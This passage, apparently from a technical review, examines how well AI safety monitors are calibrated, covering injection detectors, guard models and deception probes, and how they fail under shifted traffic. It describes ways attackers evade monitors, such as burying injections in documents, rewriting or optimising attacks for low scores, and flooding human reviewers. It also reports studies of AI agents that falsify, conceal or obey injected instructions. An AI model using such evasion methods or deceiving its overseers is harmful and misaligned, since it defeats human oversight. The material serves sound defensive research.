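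The same detector had an AUROC of 0.894 and caught 78% of those attacks, because its threshold was very low and most attacks scored above it. Its scores were useful for raising flags but unreliable as probabilities. Of the roughly 680 documents it passed, 13 (1.9%) contained an attack, yet every one of those documents had a score below 0.4%.

The 0.907 figure overstates the problem, though. The attack-only error treats 1 as the right score for every attack, but a calibrated monitor with imperfect information cannot score every attack at 1. Monitor A's probabilities were correct by construction, yet its attack-only error would be 0.40. The measure therefore mixes poor discrimination with poor calibration. Cllr is a better remedy for the dilution because it gives harmful and harmless cases equal total weight, and correct LRs still give the best expected Cllr.

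### A misplaced threshold or a failed ranking

Biswas also tested a fourth detector, a general-purpose language model asked whether a text contains a prompt injection. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" rather than "No" as the next word. Its results on the hijack documents differ sharply from those of the other three detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | Miss rate | False-positive rate | LR of a flag | LR of a pass |
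|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Prompt Guard, 86M | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| Prompt Guard, 22M | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Language-model judge | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | about 150 | 0.81 |

At the frozen threshold the judge missed more hijacks than two of the other detectors. But it still ranked hijacks above harmless documents about 91% of the time. Scores on the new documents had bunched together lower down the scale, leaving the old threshold too high. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, and the false-positive rate supports that diagnosis: the judge flagged just one harmless document, far fewer than the 1% the threshold was meant to allow. (The LR of 150 rests on that single false alarm, so it is very rough.)

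Biswas did not reset the judge's threshold, so it is less clear how much a better one would help. If the judge's scores for hijacks and non-hijacks followed bell curves of equal width, a judge with an AUROC of 0.909 would still miss about two thirds of hijacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about a quarter at 10%. The judge's calibration can be fixed, but a developer who can tolerate few false alarms might gain little from fixing it.

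Recalibration cannot fix the other three detectors, because it preserves the ranking of their scores, and they scored hijacks and harmless documents similarly. When Biswas reset their thresholds on the harmless documents to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, the detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the hijacks. A correct recalibration would turn nearly all their scores on such documents into likelihood ratios close to 1.

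Further experiments suggest why the ranking failed. ProtectAI's detector gave hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. An instruction scored 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around it but 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text, so length did not cause the drop. The smaller and larger Prompt Guards both reacted mainly to harmful wording, which a hijack need not contain. A developer would have to retrain such detectors to recognise an instruction that does not belong in the document, regardless of its content.

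These findings come from one collection of documents, in which the median document is only 19 tokens long and the injection always comes at the end. They show that both kinds of failure occur in released products, but not how common each is.

### Guard models on unfamiliar benchmarks

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues found that guard models were overconfident on jailbreaks and poorly calibrated when judging replies from a different model.

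*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison. It tested 13 guard models on seven public benchmarks excluded from the training data for the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. The table below shows six of the guards. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a ranking measure like AUROC, and a perfect score is 1. The other columns score the guards' probabilities, and lower is better.

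| Guard | Average AUPRC | Average ECE | ECE on best benchmark | ECE on worst benchmark | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.271 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.269 | 0.48 |
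| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.654 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard ranked cases best, but its calibration was middling. Calibration varied more between benchmarks than between guards. Each guard's ECE was 8 to 20 times higher on its worst benchmark than on its best, while the worst guard's average ECE was only about three times the best guard's. A buyer can therefore infer very little about a guard's ECE on their own traffic from an ECE of 0.03 on some benchmark.

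Granite Guardian did worst on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, and wrongly flagged 72% of them. Llama Guard 4's results show how ECE can hide rare, confident mistakes, as noted earlier. Its average ECE was better than Qwen3Guard's, but its log penalty was more than three times as high. A guard that reported 50% for every text would have had a penalty of 0.69, which is better than Llama Guard 4's, even though Llama Guard 4 ranked texts fairly well.

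Lek and colleagues paired the same safe reply with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. They asked each guard model to judge only the reply, so the request should have been irrelevant. Qwen3Guard's average probability of harm was 0.39 higher with the unsafe request. The average for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging replies, barely changed.

LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures of probability. Most guards predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label and takes the log of the ratio, so its score has the form of a log LR. The experiments do not show whether this design explains the good calibration, because when the researchers made the same model predict the label directly, they compared ranking and accuracy but not calibration.

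ECE figures from different papers are rarely comparable. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report values between 0.007 and 0.099 for their own guard and between 0.23 and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3, which did far better in the other paper's comparison. The two papers measure different things. ProbGuard uses roughly the first ten tokens of a reply to estimate the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe. To set the target probability for each opening, the researchers had the model complete it 16 times and judged the completions with their own classifier. If 4 of the 16 completions were unsafe, the target was 25%.

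This definition of a probability of harm is appealing because the reply could still turn out harmful or harmless. But Llama Guard 3 was trained to classify finished text, not to forecast. The test prompts also came from the same three collections as ProbGuard's training prompts, so ProbGuard's low ECE (the best in eight of nine settings) is evidence of good calibration only on traffic like its training data.

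### Holding out whole datasets

Developers often test a monitor on examples set aside at random from the data used to train it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this overstates performance. Fomin collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained simple probes on language-model activations. With a random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC was only 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the other 17 and testing on the one held out. For three other models, it dropped by between 8 and 16.5 points.

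Under the random split, a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Several datasets contain only attacks and several others contain none, so a probe that has learned the layout of the Enron emails can label them all harmless without having learned anything about injections. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods to stop a classifier from using such cues, and none improved accuracy on left-out data by more than 0.7 percentage points.

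AUROC measures only ranking, but some of Fomin's other results are relevant to calibration. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 0.4% on one set of everyday instructions and 17.4% on the Enron emails. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack in an email service than in a general chatbot, even if attacks are equally common in both.

The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. Fomin chose it to maximise F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Base rates explain part of the spread. In one of the datasets at 0.01, 95% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging nearly everything gives a high F1. In the other, Deepset, only 37% of the prompts are attacks. If the probe's scores had been calibrated there, the best threshold would have been between about 0.27 and 0.5, so a threshold of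 0.01 means that the scores were much too low. This is indirect evidence, and a Cllr or ECE for each left-out dataset would be more informative.

Changing the monitor's instructions can matter as much as changing the traffic. Fomin gave a language-model judge four differently worded prompts, and the share of document injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless text. Calibration data collected with one prompt are therefore of little use after someone edits that prompt.

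### Drift over months

Traffic also changes over time within a single dataset. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

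Nearly all the loss of evidential strength was in passes. The LR of a flag fell only from about 1,000 to 945, but the LR of a pass rose from 0.002 to 0.055, making a pass at the end of the year about 27 times weaker as evidence of innocence. A team that checked only whether its flags were still correct would have missed this change.

The decline was gradual, as was the fall in the detector's scores on the hardest jailbreaks, so the researchers could update the detector without human labels. Each week they had it label the new prompts, added them to the training data as if the labels were correct, and retrained it. Over the whole period, the updated detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for one that was never retrained, and did as well as a detector retrained on human labels.

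Self-labelling depends on having enough human labels at the start and on traffic changing slowly. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The updated detector also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Among computer-generated jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, it caught 14% of one type and 10% of another. If a detector confidently labels a new kind of attack as harmless, it will then train on that wrong label.

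Real drift may be faster than in this study, because about three quarters of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity on a website, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector. The study's miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate measure how well the detector ranks inputs at the strict end of the scale. They do not show whether a score of 0.9 meant the same in December as in March.

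### Activation probes

Kramár and colleagues designed the tests of their Gemini misuse probes around traffic changes. They trained the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, and kept long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks for the final test. They measured a weighted error rate at a threshold fixed beforehand, so the result depends on both how well the probes rank misuse above benign traffic and whether the threshold still fits.

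Long prompts caused opposite problems for different designs. Probes that average over all tokens dilute a short harmful passage, as described earlier. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight, instead raised too many false alarms on long text. The researchers' alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns and adds up the results:

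$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations for token $j$, $v_h$ holds the weights for pattern $h$, and $H$ is the number of patterns. Harmless text cannot dilute a maximum, and these probes were more accurate than averaging probes on long prompts. A related design averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

A maximum also depends on length, however, because extra tokens can raise it but never lower it. Suppose each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of pushing the score over the threshold. A 500-token prompt would then raise a false alarm 0.5% of the time and a 50,000-token prompt 39% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same, so the same score is likely to be weaker evidence in a longer prompt. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad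 generalisation needs varied training data as well as a suitable design, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain difficult even with the new designs.

For probes that detect deception by the model itself, the published evidence is mostly about ranking rather than calibration. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template instead of the deception. Fomin found the same weakness in random splits.

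Tests with more varied deception are less encouraging. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound. A developer would have to know in advance which type of deception to expect, and experiments on synthetic data suggest that the upper bound is reachable in that case.

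*AgentDecept* (2026) reports detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates as well as AUROC, which measures only ranking. It tests probes on records of AI agents at work, labelled for falsifying, concealing or equivocating, though these labels are open to doubt. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, so halving the false alarms lost two thirds of the detections. A small shift in the scores of neutral turns could change the false-alarm rate by as much, even if the threshold stayed the same.

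Even the 2% false-alarm rate is less strict than it looks, because it applies to single turns, while the 56.8% detection rate applies to whole records. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a record and errors are independent, a harmless 20-turn record has a 33% chance of being flagged. A flag on a 20-turn record would then have an LR of about 1.7, not the 28 that comes from dividing 56.8% by 2%.

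## Can a monitor be recalibrated for new traffic, and when should it abstain?

A developer can often repair a monitor's calibration after the traffic changes, but each correction suits one kind of change. The developer can seldom tell from unlabelled traffic which kind has occurred. Suppose a monitor's scores drift upwards over a week. Attacks may have become more common, so every reported probability is now too low. Or a security firm may have signed up and its engineers are sending harmless prompts full of exploit code, so high scores now overstate the probability of an attack. The drift looks the same in both cases, but the right corrections go in opposite directions. If the developer can't justify any correction, the monitor can abstain, but that makes work for reviewers and gives attackers something new to exploit.

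### Temperature scaling

Most monitors compute a number $z$, called a logit, and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant $T$ first:

$$p=\sigma(z/T)$$

The developer picks the $T$ that minimises the average logarithmic penalty on labelled cases. A $T$ of 2 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91 and a score of 0.01 into 0.09, which helps if the monitor is overconfident. This method is the straight-line correction from voice comparison with the offset set to zero, so it can correct the scale of the scores but not a shift. It never changes their order or moves a score across 0.5.

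*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling to Meta's Prompt Guard detectors and tested them on 47,611 examples, 88% of them attacks. The larger detector's logarithmic penalty fell from 5.06 to 1.10, but it still missed 93% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5, the same as before. Reporting 50% for every example would have given a lower penalty, 0.69. A high enough temperature would have pushed every score towards 0.5 and the penalty towards 0.69, so the temperature fitted on the 2,000 calibration examples was too low for the test mixture. Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, had a higher penalty, 1.43.

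Calibration on old data often fails to carry over to new data. In one experiment in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), researchers calibrated an image classifier on two collections of digits, and its expected calibration error was about ten times as high on a third.

### When only the base rate changes

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of a content filter calibrated when 20% of posts were unsafe. The share then rises to 35%. If unsafe posts look the same as before, and so do safe ones, the developer can correct every score by adding the change in the log prior odds:

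$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate and $\text{logit}(p)$ is the log of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The prior odds rise from 0.25 to 0.54, which multiplies the odds for every post by 2.15. A score of 0.50 becomes about 0.68, and 0.20 becomes 0.35. A monitor that reports likelihood ratios (LRs) needs no correction.

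Correcting the monitor's scores requires an estimate of the new base rate. If 35 of 100 randomly chosen posts are unsafe, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 26% to 44%, and the corrected value of a 0.50 score could range from 0.58 to 0.76.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) formally states the offset's assumption that $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. This is often doubtful for misuse, since attacks may become more common because somebody has found a new one that works. Suppose the whole increase from 20% to 35% comes from a new attack that the filter scores exactly as it scores safe posts. The offset turns a score of 0.02 into 0.04, but about 24% of posts with that score are now unsafe. It also turns 0.50 into 0.68, when the true figure is 56%. The correction is therefore too small at the low scores typical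 of the new attacks and too large at the higher scores typical of the old ones.

### When only the inputs change

A score can lose its calibration when the mix of inputs changes, even if each kind of input is as likely to be harmful as before. This happens because kinds of input with different rates of harm can get the same score. Suppose a monitor gives 0.3 both to exploit code, of which 10% is harmful, and to certain role-play prompts, of which 50% are. If the two are equally common, 0.3 is correct. If exploit code grows to 90% of the inputs with that score, the correct figure is 0.14.

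Importance weighting deals with this by counting each labelled calibration case in proportion to how much more common such inputs have become:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The developer then refits the calibration with these weights. If exploit code makes up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the new traffic, each exploit prompt counts five times and every other prompt counts 0.56 times. The weighting makes the calibration less precise. By a common measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 1,000 cases weighted like this are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones.

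Weighting can't help with a kind of input missing from the calibration data, because there is nothing to weight. It also can't help after a change of policy, because the old cases keep their old labels. The ratio is also hard to estimate. The usual method is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its output into a ratio.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this correction with the internal representations of four safety classifiers, which contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per input. For three of the four, the old and new inputs were perfectly separable. Every old case therefore received the same minimum permitted weight, so the correction had no effect. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which a developer could easily mistake for a good result. Compressing the representations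 to 32 numbers fixed the problem for the two classifiers on which Leong tested it, but the problem returned at 128 numbers.

### Refitting on fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to label some of the new traffic and refit the line, which doesn't require knowing what kind of change has occurred. Roitman recommends 50 to 200 labels and estimates that they recover 80–90% of the lost calibration, though this is a rule of thumb. When attacks are rare, a random sample that small may contain none. The developer can label more of the high-scoring inputs and weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, but the sample will still include few, if any, low-scoring attacks.

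Refitting also assumes that the monitor's scores still rank cases correctly on the new traffic. A 2026 audit of two audio deepfake detectors found that this held for only one of them. Both were trained on one collection of recordings and performed badly on another. Moving the threshold cut SSL-AASIST's error rate from 28.7% to 4.2%, but AASIST's only from 37.4% to 28.9%. Refitting AASIST's last layer brought its error rate down to 23.0%. Its internal representation no longer separated real speech from fake well enough for any simple repair to work.

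As with AASIST, resetting the thresholds did not fix the injection detectors that Biswas tested on documents. After the reset, they missed nearly all the hijacks, as described earlier, and at least 68% of the scams.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods limit how often the monitor is wrong, which is a more modest goal than producing correct probabilities. They don't need the monitor's scores to be calibrated.

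1. For each of $n$ labelled calibration cases, compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the monitor gave to the true label.
2. Choose an error rate $\epsilon$. Sort the nonconformity scores and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $(1-\epsilon)(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.7, a label is kept when the monitor gives it a probability of at least 0.3. An input with a 95% probability of harm then gets only the label "harmful", but one with a 60% probability gets both labels, so the monitor abstains. If $\hat q$ were 0.2, the second input would get neither label, and the monitor would also abstain.

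The set of surviving labels is guaranteed to contain the true one at least 90% of the time if the 100 cases (99 old and one new) are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor monitor, which will abstain more often than a good one.

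The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as many new inputs. For any one set of 99 cases, the figure could easily be 85% or 94%. The 90% is also an average over harmful and harmless inputs. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that called everything harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. A developer can calibrate the two classes separately to get a guarantee for each, provided there are enough harmful examples.

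Distribution shift breaks exchangeability because the order now matters. If attackers began paraphrasing their prompts yesterday, today's inputs will land in the top ten ranks far more than 10% of the time. Leong found that the four classifiers' label sets contained the true label 88–92% of the time on familiar traffic, but only 18–40% of the time on paraphrased harmful prompts.

Importance weights can in theory restore the guarantee. They raised one classifier's coverage from 40% to 79% but barely changed the other three. For Llama Guard 3, on a different set of prompts, compressing the representations first raised coverage from 56% to 89%. These gains are hard to interpret because the calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones nearly all harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs, which violates the assumption behind the weights. Leong also didn't measure how often the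 sets contained both labels, and a monitor that always keeps both reaches 100% coverage.

### Controlling the rate of false alarms

Conformal risk control extends the same argument to other error rates, including false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses it to stop a model in the middle of a reply. After each step, a second model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The developer runs the monitor on $n$ safe outputs and picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

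$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $k(\lambda)$ is the number of safe outputs that set off an alarm at any step. The added 1 treats the next output as if it were a false alarm too. For a limit of 5%, 99 safe outputs allow four false alarms, and with fewer than 19 outputs no threshold qualifies.

This limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for, say, 95% of those sets, but it needs more data. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% limit then requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

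The DeepLearning.AI summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives results for the average version at a false-alarm limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 80% of a small model's wrong solutions to maths problems, as many as a more complicated method that analyses the whole history of scores. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, it raised alarms earlier than the complicated method but caught 32%, compared with 54%. If its false-alarm rate was close to the limit, an alarm on those conversations had an LR of only 1.6. A monitor can therefore stay within its false-alarm limit and still provide almost no evidence of harm.

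The calibration and test cases in these experiments came from the same datasets, so the results don't show what happens under shift. Gao's results do show this, for probes trained to predict whether an AI agent would obey a prompt injection. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks.

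### Detecting the shift

Every guarantee depends on the traffic staying the same, so a developer needs a warning when it changes. Labels usually arrive too late, but the monitor's scores are available immediately. Leong compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. An alarm went off when the gap exceeded a threshold that streams of unchanged traffic had rarely reached.

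The experiment crossed four classifiers with five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, and a separate control stream had no shift. All 800 runs eventually triggered an alarm. Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections, because in the others the alarm came before the shift or the control stream triggered one too. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The table gives delays averaged over both windows for three of the shifts.

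| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Known jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes | Control streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

These delays are optimistic for real traffic, because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to almost entirely harmful ones. In a simulation with DeBERTa, the method detected 80% of shifts only when shifted prompts made up about 20% of the traffic. It would not detect an attacker who sends 1 in 10,000 prompts.

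False alarms are a bigger problem than they look in the table. Each control stream was only 500 prompts long and had a 2–9.5% chance of a false alarm. A service with a million inputs a day processes 2,000 stretches of that length, so it would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day. When Leong mixed in harmless code, creative writing and other material, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

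An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the monitor may be as accurate as before. In one of the five shifts, the alarms went off even though most of the shifted text the classifiers processed was harmless, because the software had cut off long prompts before the harmful part. Missing attacks is a worse error. When Leong streamed 22 attacks that DeBERTa had wrongly given low scores, the method missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks on a classifier get scores like those of harmless prompts. A shift alarm is best treated as a reason to collect labels.

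### Neutral evidence and missing evidence

Reviewers may confuse an LR near 1 with a statement that no valid result exists. An LR of 1 means that the developer has tested the monitor on plenty of similar cases and found the score equally common among harmful and harmless ones, so the prior odds don't change. If there are no similar cases, the LR is unknown and could be 0.01 or 100. Having software report 1 by default in that situation amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are harmful exactly as often as familiar ones.

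An experiment by Leong shows how this can go wrong. Leong asked reasoning models to score prompts under a cap on the number of tokens they could produce. Under a tight cap, the models used up their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply, which monitoring software may convert into a default score. With a cap of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced no valid scores in 100 attempts. To give a valid score half the time, o3 needed 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. Under a cap of 80, say, most of the missing scores would belong to the attacks, so a missing score would itself be evidence of an attack. (The attacks were also longer, and long harmless prompts might go missing too.)

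On Gao's second set of agent tasks, the monitor abstained because there were only 23 independent harmless calibration cases, and the strict guarantee needs 29 even for a 10% limit on false alarms. It therefore raised no false alarms, but Gao rightly did not count that as a success. The same 23 cases would have been enough for the weaker guarantee, which limits false alarms to 5% on average, so whether a valid result exists depends partly on which guarantee the developer has promised.

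The decision to abstain should depend on whether suitable calibration data exist, as it does in trial-based calibration for speaker recognition, rather than on whether the monitor chooses its own "uncertain" option. Roitman reports that some models choose that option too rarely, settling for a bad answer, and others choose it when a good answer is available.

### What abstention costs

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and its monitor abstains on 2% of them, or 20,000. At the earlier figure of \$5 per review, or about six minutes of staff time, having people review them all would cost \$100,000 a day and require 250 people working eight hours each.

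Whether reviewing the abstentions is worthwhile depends on how many attacks that 2% of traffic contains. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there are 100 attacks a day. If attacks are as common among the abstentions as in other traffic, reviewers would see two of them, and at \$5,000 per missed attack the reviews would save \$10,000 at most. To break even, reviewers would have to find 20 attacks in the 20,000 inputs. If they recognise every attack they see, the abstentions would need to contain 20% of all attacks, so abstention would need an LR of about 10 in favour of misuse. If they recognise only half, the LR would need to be about 20.

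So a developer shouldn't assume that every abstention needs human review. A slower model can examine most of them first; the language-model judge that Lan and colleagues used took about four seconds per input. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the abstentions would give a rough idea of how often these inputs are harmful. Holding every unfamiliar input for review would delay nearly 20,000 harmless users a day, so it makes sense to hold only those that could do immediate damage, such as a request that would have an agent run code on somebody's server.

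### Do the uncertain cases reach the reviewers?

Many systems escalate an input when the monitor's score is close to the middle of the range. This works only if the monitor's mistakes are among its uncertain cases.

In the audit of audio deepfake detectors, errors on unfamiliar recordings often didn't have low confidence. AASIST's confidence was a good guide to its errors on recordings like its training data, but on the unfamiliar collection it rejected about 70% of genuine speech as fake. Among the genuine clips, using low confidence to distinguish the wrongly rejected from the correctly accepted gave an AUROC of 0.34, so AASIST tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A rule that sent its low-confidence clips to a person would have sent almost none of the errors. For SSL-AASIST the AUROC was 0.58, hardly better than chance. Two related detectors can't show how common this is, but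 any monitor can make high-confidence errors if a shift moves a whole class of inputs well past its threshold.

For prompt injection, Lan and colleagues sent the most uncertain inputs to a language-model reviewer and increased the share until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. All three detectors had to escalate about 92% of inputs to reach that target. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed had an average score of 0.011 before rescaling, so many of them were among the last to be escalated. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it didn't change which inputs were escalated first. The system also flagged 41–46% of harmless inputs, partly because the researchers had set the reviewer's threshold to put avoiding misses far ahead of avoiding false alarms. The test set consisted mostly of attacks, so the 92% figure isn't a forecast for ordinary traffic.

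The alternative is to escalate inputs that look unfamiliar, whatever their score, but harmless inputs can look unfamiliar too. The audit also included a detector of unusual activity inside AASIST, meant to catch adversarial audio. With its threshold set on clean recordings, the detector flagged 73% of harmless clips that had been compressed, resampled or mixed with faint noise.

### Attackers who exploit abstention

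The main objection to recalibration and abstention is that an attacker can choose the inputs. An attacker can avoid review by writing attacks that look familiar, or overwhelm the reviewers by sending masses of strange but harmless text. Both tactics deliberately break exchangeability, so the conformal guarantees no longer apply.

Disguising an injection makes it less likely to work. Biswas's rewriting program got nearly all its injections past the larger Prompt Guard, but the share that still worked on the target model fell from 38% to 15%. About one attack in six or seven therefore both works and passes with high confidence. Biswas considers this a lower bound because the program was weak.

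A second monitor makes it harder to disguise an attack. Leong took 49 attacks optimised to get low scores from DeBERTa and checked whether other classifiers disagreed with those scores. Llama Guard 3 disagreed on 37 of them and Text-Moderation on 46. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and 0.7% of harmless prompts, which gives its flag a likelihood ratio of about 120. It would still raise 7,000 false alarms on a million harmless prompts. The defence is much weaker if the attacker has a copy of both monitors. In a test with two versions of one classifier, attacks optimised against both succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful.

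Random review is harder to evade because inputs are picked regardless of their properties. At a million inputs a day, reviewing 0.1% of those that pass costs \$5,000 a day. A single attack would almost certainly go unreviewed, but a campaign of 5,000 attacks would have a 99% chance of having at least one reviewed, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

Flooding, in which an attacker overloads reviewers with escalated inputs, may be the more practical attack. Roitman describes an experiment on Jev in which adding one unsupported opinion to the input pushed 38% of its confident predictions below 0.8, the threshold for escalation. Suppose a team can review 20,000 inputs a day and an attacker adds 80,000 strange ones to the usual 20,000. If reviewers choose at random, a real attack in the queue has a one in five chance of being seen. If the system lets unreviewed inputs through,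 that attack will probably get through, and if it blocks them, it will also block thousands of innocent users.

No default solves both problems, so the operator has to limit how much of the queue one attacker can occupy. The operator can cap the number of reviews per account, group near-identical inputs and review one from each group, and put inputs that could trigger dangerous actions first. An attacker can weaken the caps by using thousands of accounts, and the grouping by using a language model to vary the text. A flood is still easy to detect without any labels, because it produces a jump in the abstention rate, such as from 2% to 9%. An attacker who sends a few familiar-looking inputs doesn't cause such a jump.

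## How strong a verdict can scarce or doubtful test cases support?

A likelihood ratio (LR) much larger than the number of harmless cases in a monitor's test is hard to defend, and a few wrong labels lower the limit further. The problem is worse for monitors that look for deception or scheming (a model secretly working against its developer), because there may be no undisputed harmful cases to test them on. Developers then have to stage some and decide how far the results apply to unstaged deception.

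### Test size and the largest defensible ratio

Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 attacks and flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts. Dividing the 90% detection rate by a false-positive rate of zero gives an infinite likelihood ratio (LR), which would justify any action against the next user the monitor flags. But a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also flag none of 3,000 harmless prompts about one time in twenty, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is therefore about 0.1%, and a flag supports an LR of about 0.9/0.001, or 900.

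With no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless cases, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is roughly $3/n$. To support an LR of 10,000, the developer would have to show a false-positive rate of at most 0.009%, which would take about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm among the 3,000 harmless cases would lower the supported LR from 900 to about 570. In the earlier cost example, blocking an account required an LR of 1,000 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the LR of 900 supported by 3,000 cases without a false alarm would not quite justify a block.

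The number of attacks matters much less for flags. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100 attacks, the 95% lower bound on its catch rate is about 84%, which would reduce the LR only from 900 to about 840. The strength of a pass depends mainly on the number of attacks. A monitor that caught all 100 could still have a miss rate of 3%, so a pass would support an LR no lower than about 0.03. Real attacks are usually scarcer than harmless prompts, so developers will find it harder to support strong passes than strong flags.

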